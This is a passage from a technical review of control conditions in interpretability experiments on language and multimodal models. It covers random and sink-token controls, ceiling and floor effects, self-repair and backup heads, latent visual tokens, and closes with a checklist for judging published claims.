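| Unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| True word | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Two people graded the first two rows without knowing which was which. The zeros in the other rows come from searching for the correct word, which can overcount corrections but is unlikely to miss many.

Only the target corrected the answer in 11 cases, and only the random direction corrected it in none. If the two were equally effective, each of these cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the probability of an 11–0 split favouring either one would be 2 × (1/2)¹¹ = 0.00098. A few prompts concern the same fact, so they aren't fully independent, but even a 9–0 split would give p = 0.004.

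The random direction is a weak control because removing it changed only 7 outputs, while removing the target direction changed 22. The two vectors have the same length, but the size of the displacement depends on how far the hidden states extend along each direction. One way to allow for this difference is to compare only the changed outputs. Of the target's 22 changes, 11 were corrections, compared with none of the random direction's 7. If the changed outputs were independent, the probability that all 11 corrections would fall among the target's changes by chance would be about 2%. This is still evidence of specificity, but it is much weaker than the p-value of 0.00098 suggests.

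Davide and Collovà argue that disturbance isn't the explanation because removing the true word's direction changed 12 outputs and corrected none. But the model needs that direction to give the right answer. In a separate check on 116 prompts that it had answered correctly, removing the direction eliminated the true word from 99 answers. This control could therefore hardly have produced corrections, whatever the effect of disturbance. A better control would remove the direction of another wrong answer, scaled to change about as many outputs as the target.

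McNemar's test treats the prompts as the sample, so it doesn't account for variation between random vectors. If all 25 prompts shared one random vector, the randomisation test would have only one draw, and its p-value could not fall below 0.5. Repeating the control with 99 random vectors would show whether zero corrections is typical of them.

### Ceilings, floors and the choice of scale

Ablating a control can seem to have no effect because the model was very sure of its answer. For example, if a question has only two possible answers, the logit difference alone determines the probability. Ablating the control tokens might lower that difference by 2, and ablating the target tokens by 5.

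| Starting probability | Drop from control | Drop from target | Contrast in probability | Contrast in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 3 |

The control has the same effect on the logits in both rows. It removes most of a starting probability of 0.50 but only 0.06 from a starting probability of 0.99, so a reader who saw only the second row would conclude that random tokens hardly matter. The contrast between target and control is almost five times as large in that row, although nothing about the tokens has changed. Studies that keep only examples the model answers correctly and confidently will produce many cases like the second row.

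Accuracy is even less sensitive, because an answer changes only when the logit difference crosses zero. At a probability of 0.99, the logit difference is 4.6, so the control lowers it to 2.6 and every correct answer stays correct. Neo and colleagues lost no yes-or-no answers when they replaced 40 random tokens in LLaVA, but the replacement could still have changed the logit differences without moving any across zero.

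Conversely, the target and control can look equivalent when both scores are near the floor. In the layer-removal study, the intact model averaged about 0.48 over five benchmarks. The average fell to 0.210 when the attention layers were removed and to 0.206 when six random layers were removed. By then the model was close to chance on the multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science and had fallen to zero in mathematics. Accuracy had little room left to show which removal was worse, but perplexity could still rise.

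The logit difference, which Zhang and Nanda recommend, has neither limit, but it can exaggerate changes of no practical importance. A drop from 15 to 10 counts as much as a drop from 2 to −3, but only the second changes the answer. Reporting the contrast in both logits and probability, along with the starting probabilities, lets readers see when the two measures lead to different conclusions.

### Dividing by a small loss

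Palit and colleagues divided the gain from restoration by the loss from corruption. This makes examples comparable but gives extreme values when the corruption barely lowered the probability.

| Clip | Clean | Corrupted | Target restored | Control restored | Target's recovery | Control's recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 3.00 | −0.50 |

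In clip B the corruption removed only 0.02, so dividing by it turns small fluctuations of 0.06 for the target and −0.01 for the control into recoveries of 3.0 and −0.5. The mean recovery is 1.75 for the target and −0.125 for the control, a contrast of 1.88, nearly all of it from clip B.

Dividing the total gain by the total loss avoids the problem. Restoring the target then recovers 0.36 of the 0.62 lost, or 58%, and restoring the control recovers 0.14, or 23%. The researcher can instead exclude clips whose loss is below a threshold, provided the threshold is set before anyone sees the restoration results. Capping each recovery at 0 and 1 works less well, because it changes clip B's −0.50 to 0 and its 3.00 to 1 but still gives the clip full weight.

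### When another copy takes over

A correct test of the contrast can still miss a target that matters if other tokens hold the same information. In the workshop example, suppose the workbench tokens and the tokens for the hand holding the tool both contain the identity of the sound. The researcher ablates each set alone, then both together.

| Tokens ablated | Probability of "drill" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
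| None | 0.80 | |
| Workbench | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Hand | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Workbench and hand | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Workbench and random | 0.76 | 0.04 |

Removing the workbench alone does no more harm than removing random tokens, so the contrast is zero. Removing both copies has an effect of 0.45, nine times the sum of the separate effects. The last row gives the right control for the joint ablation, in which the workbench is removed along with as many random tokens as there are in the hand. Comparing the two shows that the damage comes from removing the second copy, not just from removing more tokens.

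More random draws would not have revealed the second copy, so the researcher has to guess where it is or search for it. If the researcher tries many partners and keeps the most damaging one, each random control set needs the same search, because the worst of fifty partners will look harmful by chance.

### Self-repair in language models

Self-repair occurs when later parts of a model make up some of the loss from an ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate of about 70% from *The Hydra Effect* by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), who replaced the output of whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less. Together, these two changes restored about 70% of the loss at the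 middle layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it

If a head contributes 0.5 to the answer's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the answer's logit rose after the ablation. Part of the repair happens without any backup component, because the model rescales its last hidden state before computing the logits. Removing a head often shortens that vector, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this rescaling.

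Variable repair is a problem for the contrast because the model may compensate more for one intervention than the other. If it compensates for 70% of the target's lost contribution and none of the random tokens', a target that contributes three times as much as the control will appear slightly less important. These studies ablated layers and heads in text-only models, so the size of the effect for visual or audio tokens is unknown. Attention does shift from a blocked visual sink to the text sink, which suggests that the effect isn't zero.

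Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much backup heads can hide the effect of removing other heads. Removing the three heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small's two-name task lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. When they also removed eight known backup heads, the drop was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

To find such backups, they measured each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the three main heads, then ranked the heads by the increase. This ranking identified the backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. As an unusually strict control, they generated 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the real set in damage, displacement and depth. Removing those sets instead gave a score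 of 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the three main heads and not to damage in general. The same procedure would work for tokens, with the target set in place of the three heads.

### Whether backups switch on

These backups may be active even before something fails. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair in the two-name task to two heads that normally suppress the answer. Removing the main heads leaves less support for the answer, so these two heads suppress it less.

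Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this into a general account. They asked four language models whether statements were true and varied the strength λ of the main signal for the verdict, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later component r then followed

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where own_r doesn't depend on the signal and γ_r is fixed. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the signal all the time, so removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair.

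Lines fitted at three ablation strengths predicted the results at two others to within a median of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence that these components respond gradually rather than switching suddenly. But Ahmad and colleagues chose them because their output vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model. If compensation is proportional to the signal removed, a weaker ablation doesn't avoid compensation, because the model still compensates for the same share of a smaller loss.

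Models also recover from damaged inputs, which affects the corrupted run in a restoration experiment. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted parts of text prompts and compared the examples that models still answered correctly with those they got wrong. They measured how far the answer's logit departed from a straight-line prediction as the last token's state moved from clean to corrupted. At full corruption, the departure was about eight times as large for the examples that models got wrong.

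Tracing studies often keep only examples that the model gets wrong after corruption. Effects are least likely to be additive in these examples, so restoring two token sets together is a better way to measure their joint effect than summing their separate gains.

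## What each pattern of results supports

The claim a result supports depends on how the target compares with each control. In the table below, tokens "matter" if they are necessary for the answer (in an ablation) or sufficient to bring part of it back (in a restoration).

| Result | Strongest claim it allows | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Target above random tokens and sinks | These tokens matter more than equally many others, and heavy attention alone doesn't explain why | Other tokens hold copies, or a solid block elsewhere would do as well |
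| Target equal to random tokens | There is no evidence that the location matters | The information is spread out, or the two sets overlap |
| Target above random tokens, equal to sinks | The target matters more than typical tokens, but no more than heavily attended ones | The sinks hold the same information |
| Sinks above target | The target is not the most important of the sets tested | The sinks carry the information, or the model needs them whatever the input |
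| Sink control collapses the model | None from the sink comparison; the comparison with random tokens still stands | Anything |
| Nothing moves | The model can answer without these tokens' information, provided that the same intervention has an effect where it should | The information takes another route, or the measure is too coarse |

Two effects count as equal only if the confidence interval for their difference rules out any difference large enough to matter. A wide interval that includes zero does not show that the effects are equal or that they differ.

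None of the rows is enough by itself to establish a cross-modal effect. Establishing one also requires a design like that of Jung and colleagues, in which only the other modality differs between the two runs.

The same target can also fall in different rows depending on the corruption. Their object tokens ranked below the sinks when the corruption was silence and above them when it was the mean embedding.

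### Different outcomes, different verdicts

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether Stable Diffusion 3 depends on its attention sinks. The model turns a written prompt into a picture by removing noise over a series of steps, and its text and image tokens attend to one another. In layer 12, where sinks were strongest, they found the token that received the most attention in each head at each step and cut its weight to almost zero. They used the same random seed with and without this change, so any difference in the picture came from it.

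On 553 prompts, the match between picture and prompt hardly changed, as measured by CLIP-T, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two. CLIP-T changed by −0.0005 (95% interval −0.0017 to 0.0007). On that evidence, the sinks have no meaningful effect.

They then compared masking sinks with masking the same number of random tokens on 64 prompts, this time masking the same tokens in every head. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, and HPS-v2 is a model that predicts which pictures people prefer.

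| Outcome | One token masked | More tokens masked |
|---|---|---|
| Visual change (LPIPS) | Sinks 0.347, random 0.053 | Sinks 0.436, random 0.104 (5 tokens) |
| Predicted preference, sinks minus random | −0.002, not significant | −0.005 (10 tokens), −0.020 (50 tokens) |
| Match with the prompt, change from masking sinks | −0.001, not significant | −0.002, not significant (50 tokens) |

Masking one sink changed the picture's appearance, as measured by LPIPS, more than six times as much as masking one random token, which would suggest that sinks are important. The CLIP-T scores alone, which measure how well the picture matches the prompt, would suggest that they are dispensable. Wu and Summa conclude from both results that sinks are unnecessary for matching the prompt but seem to carry information about how the picture develops.

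The first conclusion is well supported when few tokens are masked. The paper treats a CLIP-T change below 0.002 as negligible, a threshold set in advance, and the interval from the 553 prompts lies within that margin. With 50 tokens masked and only 64 prompts, the interval runs from −0.008 to 0.004, so it doesn't rule out a loss four times the margin. The paper nonetheless describes the match as robust at every strength.

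Much of the sixfold difference could be between text and image tokens rather than between sinks and ordinary tokens. Nearly all the sinks (47,999 of 48,000 recorded) were text tokens, but Wu and Summa don't say whether the random tokens were too. If the random tokens came from the whole sequence, most were image tokens, which far outnumber text tokens. In a separate test, masking only the top text tokens changed the picture by 0.160, while masking only the top image tokens changed it by 0.037. Random text tokens would be a better control because they would be the same type of token as the sinks.

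### When the control token is the mechanism

Some models have a sink that carries most of the visual information. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of model. Chameleon and Emu3 were trained from scratch to generate both text and images, while models such as LLaVA build on an existing language model. In all of them, an end-of-image token separates the image from the text that follows.

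Serra and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending either to this one token or to all the image tokens before it. They used 2,000 examples from each benchmark. The scores below are for visual question answering (VQAv2) and image captioning (MS-COCO).

| Model | Blocked tokens | Questions | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | None | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 |
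| | All image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | None | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| | All image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | None | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| | All image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, blocking the text's attention to the end-of-image token hurt performance more than blocking its attention to all the image tokens. The end-of-image token can attend to the image, so it still passed on image information when the text could not attend to the image tokens directly. Emu3 showed the same ordering only on some tasks, although Serra and colleagues write that it matches Chameleon. On question answering, blocking the image tokens hurt Emu3 more.

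Suppose a researcher studying Chameleon hypothesizes that the tokens covering an object carry its identity, and chooses the end-of-image token as a sink control because it is structural and receives heavy attention. The control would probably do far more harm than the target. The researcher might be right to conclude that the object tokens hold nothing special, but would be wrong to attribute the control's effect to generic disruption, because the end-of-image token is the main carrier of the object's identity. Restricting the pool to image tokens usually prevents a sink control from breaking the model, but here it would exclude that carrier.

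A token that receives heavy attention doesn't necessarily carry the image's information either. In Chameleon's middle and late layers, the last image token received 66% to 86% of the text's attention to the image part of the prompt, but it appears to hold almost no information about the animal pictured. Serra and colleagues checked whether pictures of the same kind of animal had similar hidden states at each token. The overlap between an image's 30 nearest neighbours and its own class was close to zero for the last image token and above 0.4 for the end-of-image token, which also received heavy attention.

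The strongest evidence comes from their donor experiment, which put the end-of-image state from a picture of one animal into a run with a picture of another. The donor's animal then became more probable than the original one in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but the swap had no measurable effect in LLaVA. A sink that only stabilizes the computation could not steer the answer toward a particular animal. This is the experiment to run next when sinks outrank the target.

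Further training can also remove the dependence on the end-of-image token. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the models with that token masked, and performance without it rose almost to normal. The claim that visual information passes through one token therefore applies to the models as originally trained, not to every model with the same architecture.

### When random units do as well

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, report that the target and the random control gave equal results. Their data came from 278 people with aphasia, a loss of language ability that often follows a stroke, who had named 175 pictures. Each response was assigned to one of seven categories, such as correct, related in meaning or not a real word. Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce each person's mix of responses by damaging LLaVA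 1.6.

They added random noise to the weights attached to some of the 5,120 dimensions ("units") of one layer. They varied the layer, the share of units and the amount of noise to get 4,000 settings, and ran each with 50 random seeds. A setting matched a patient if at least six of the seven category counts were within the variation expected when a person repeats the test.

The main experiment damaged randomly chosen units. A comparison experiment damaged the same number of units, selected because their activity differed most between pictures during naming. Damaging the selected units matched 58.3% of patients, compared with 59.4% for random units, a difference of three people. The paper concludes that the match depends on the layer, the share of units damaged and the noise level, not on which units are damaged. It limits this conclusion to the overall matching rate and leaves differences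 between individual units to later work.

Dropping the claim about particular units was the right response to this pattern, but the comparison was a weak test of that claim because the random sets could include selected units. If both sets contain 70% of the layer's units, a random set includes, on average, 70% of the selected ones, and at 100% the two sets are identical. For six patients whose matches the paper shows in detail, the best settings damaged between 30% and 90% of the units. A more informative comparison would damage only small shares of the units and exclude the selected units from the random draw.

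The size of the gap is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues report 59.4% for the same 20 seeds they used for the selected units. Elsewhere in the supplement, what appears to be the same measure is 62.9% for 20 seeds and 59.4% for all 50. If 62.9% is the right comparison, the gap is 13 patients instead of three.

Their headline result has a different problem, which is that they ran a much larger search for the target than for the baseline. For 97.8% of patients, at least one of the 200,000 runs produced a match. They write that this greatly exceeds their random baselines, but those baselines searched only five settings per attempt. When both searches were limited to five settings, real settings matched 34.9% of patients, and artificial settings, which broke the links between categories, matched 25.8%. That comparison supports a modest claim that the model's errors occur together in somewhat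 the same way as the patients'. The 97.8% also falls to 55.8% if we take the median over seeds at each patient's best setting instead of the best seed.

### When unrelated tasks fall as far

A larger effect from intervening on the target than on random tokens or directions shows that the target matters to the model's output, but not what role it plays. A control task can help identify that role. The researcher applies the same intervention on questions that shouldn't need the information the target is thought to carry, and checks whether the model still performs as well on them.

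*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* uses both kinds of control. The researchers computed the difference between a model's average text vector and average image vector, then removed that direction from the hidden states while the model answered text-only questions. They compared spatial tasks, such as following a list of moves, with symbolic tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions.

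| Intervention | Spatial tasks | Symbolic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, one direction in layer 5 | −27.6 points | +5.6 points |
| BAGEL, 16 directions in its image-understanding path | −19.7 points | −32.3 points |

The Chameleon result is selective, and none of 101 random directions matched the effect. The researchers also tested directions that removed as much of the hidden state's squared length as the real one. Over the first eight layers, removing the real direction hurt spatial tasks 15.2 points more than symbolic ones, compared with an average difference of −1.9 points for the matched directions.

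BAGEL has separate paths for understanding and generating images. In the understanding path, removing one direction had no significant selective effect, and removing 16 harmed symbolic tasks more than spatial ones. The researchers conclude that this path contains spatial information entangled with general ability. A classifier could read the relevant direction with 73% accuracy, which supports the claim that some spatial information is there. But the damage would look the same if removing 16 important directions simply disrupted the model. Amplifying these directions after an earlier ablation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because it raised spatial accuracy by 6.9 points and symbolic accuracy by 5.1. The researchers also describe the understanding path as a distributed backup, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that they found no selective way to intervene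 there.

The two kinds of control sometimes give conflicting results. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the chosen direction beat every random one by a wide margin, but it also damaged tasks with little spatial content. In BAGEL's generation path, removing one direction hurt spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than symbolic ones, but it also lowered the score on a school mathematics benchmark by 53.6 points. The researchers attribute this to too strong an intervention and don't count it as support for their hypothesis.

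The main spatial task has a further weakness. It asks whether a list of moves leads back to the starting point, so guessing yes or no would give about 50%. Chameleon-7B scored 41.2% and Emu3 scored 41.6% before any intervention, and removing the direction in Emu3's early layers lowered its score to zero. A model that had only lost track of space should still be right about half the time if it guessed. Perhaps these models stopped giving usable answers, or gave consistently wrong ones. The logical expressions need "true" or "false", so they would not reveal a problem specific to "yes" and "no". (The study also includes mental rotation and paper-folding tasks with Qwen3-VL models, which do not depend on this task.)

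### When the sink control breaks the model

A score far below guessing is also the clearest sign that a sink control has failed. When Yoo and colleagues disabled the text sink in Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy fell to zero. On one part of their benchmark, which asks whether sound and picture match, the intact model scored 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Losing the ability to do this task would barely have changed the score, so the drop to zero must mean that the model's output became unusable.

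How much a head attends to sinks doesn't predict such damage well, so an attention map can't replace the test on unrelated questions. In the same model, Yoo and colleagues removed single attention heads and measured the change in accuracy on questions where sound can mislead the model about the picture. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.76 raised accuracy by 0.88 points, while removing one with a score of 0.78 lowered it by 3.43 points.

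If the control breaks the model, the researcher can choose other sinks or weaken the intervention on both sets until the model gives valid answers again.

### When nothing moves

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) examines four vision-language models that generate a few extra vectors, called latent tokens, before answering. These tokens are supposed to represent an intermediate picture, such as an enlarged detail. The researchers kept the question and image the same and replaced only the content of the latent tokens, so the control tests the effect of their content rather than their position.

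The table gives accuracy in percent. Correct latents come from the intermediate picture that the model's own latents are meant to represent. The first two models are the versions their developers released, and the Monet version is from before its reinforcement-learning stage. The last two columns are versions of a third model, LanteRn, that Viveiros and colleagues trained on tasks designed to make the latent tokens useful.

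| Latent content | LVR | Monet | LanteRn, detail hidden | LanteRn, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct latents | 77 | 77 | 75 | 86 |
| The model's own | 73 | 76 | | 33 |
| From an unrelated picture | 73 | 75 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 74 | 71 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 76 | 41 | 59 | 25 |

No replacement lowered LVR's accuracy. Replacing Monet's latents with zeros lowered its accuracy by 35 points, but using latents from an unrelated picture lowered it by only one, and skipping the latent tokens raised it to 78%. Viveiros and colleagues reason that if one replacement contains nothing about the answer and does no harm, the model doesn't need the original content to reach that accuracy. The drop with zeros then shows only that Monet can't handle zeros, just as CoVT couldn't handle plain noise.

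The last two columns are positive controls, which show that the test can detect reliance on latent tokens when it exists. In one, Viveiros and colleagues hid the relevant part of the input picture, so only the latent tokens could supply it. In the other, the model had to work out the rotation between two shapes, apply it to a third, and choose the result from four options. The correct latents showed the rotation. Replacing the correct latents lowered scores by at least 14 points in the first task and 56 in the second.

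A null result can also occur because accuracy is already near chance. On the rotation task, LanteRn scored 33% with its own latent tokens, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so replacing them could hardly reduce accuracy. The model uses good latent tokens when it is given them but can't produce them itself, so testing only its own latents would have suggested that it ignores latent tokens.

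Viveiros and colleagues conclude that the released models bypass their latent tokens, because most training examples use latents that repeat part of the input picture. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) explains that this is possible because the layers that produce the answer can still attend to the original image, so adding latent tokens doesn't force information through them. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) found that much of the benefit from latent tokens doesn't require their content, and attributes that benefit partly to the markers at either end of the latent sequence and to the answer format.

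Even if a model bypasses its latent tokens, they could still hold useful content that duplicates what the image provides. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) tested this for Monet by giving the model only the latent tokens and a question about the same part of the picture. Monet did worse than models that guessed from the question's text alone, so its latent tokens appear to be insufficient as well as unnecessary.

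The conclusion may not extend to every such model. In *UniVLR* (2026), zeroing the latent tokens, adding noise to them and repeating the first one all lowered accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that the tokens carry task-relevant information. Monet shows that zeros and noise can't establish that. Repetition is better evidence because it uses a vector the model produced, but latents from an unrelated picture would make a stronger test.

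The same problem arises with sound. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that blocking attention from generated text to audio tokens did not make descriptions of sounds worse, because the models inferred the sounds from the picture. This null result shows that the models don't need direct attention to the audio when the picture reveals the sound. Testing whether they use the audio at all requires clips whose sound and picture don't match, which the study also includes.

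### A checklist for published claims

| What to check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| The intact model scores well above guessing, and intervening on all candidate tokens has an effect | Ranking tokens when there is nothing to find |
| Running the intervention code with the original values leaves the output unchanged | A bug that looks like an effect |
| Control tokens come from the same modality as the target and could have held the information | Mistaking a difference between modalities, or an empty control, for a special target |
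| Target and control match in number, shape and displacement | Mistaking a larger disturbance for more information |
| The paper reports how far the target, random and sink sets overlap | A contrast that overlap has shrunk |
| The paper names the rule for finding sinks, and the model still works on unrelated questions without them | A control that consists of ordinary tokens or breaks the model |
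| The target and control had the same search over layers, settings and seeds | Comparing the best of many attempts with a typical one |
| The paper gives a confidence interval for the contrast itself | Inferring a difference from two separate tests, or equality from a small sample |
| The result holds with another replacement or corruption and another outcome measure | An artefact of one method, or an effect that a coarse measure missed |
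| A donor state moves the answer toward the donor's answer | Mistaking a structural role for information |
| For a cross-modal claim, only the other modality differs between the clean and corrupted runs | Counting information that the tokens already had from their own modality |
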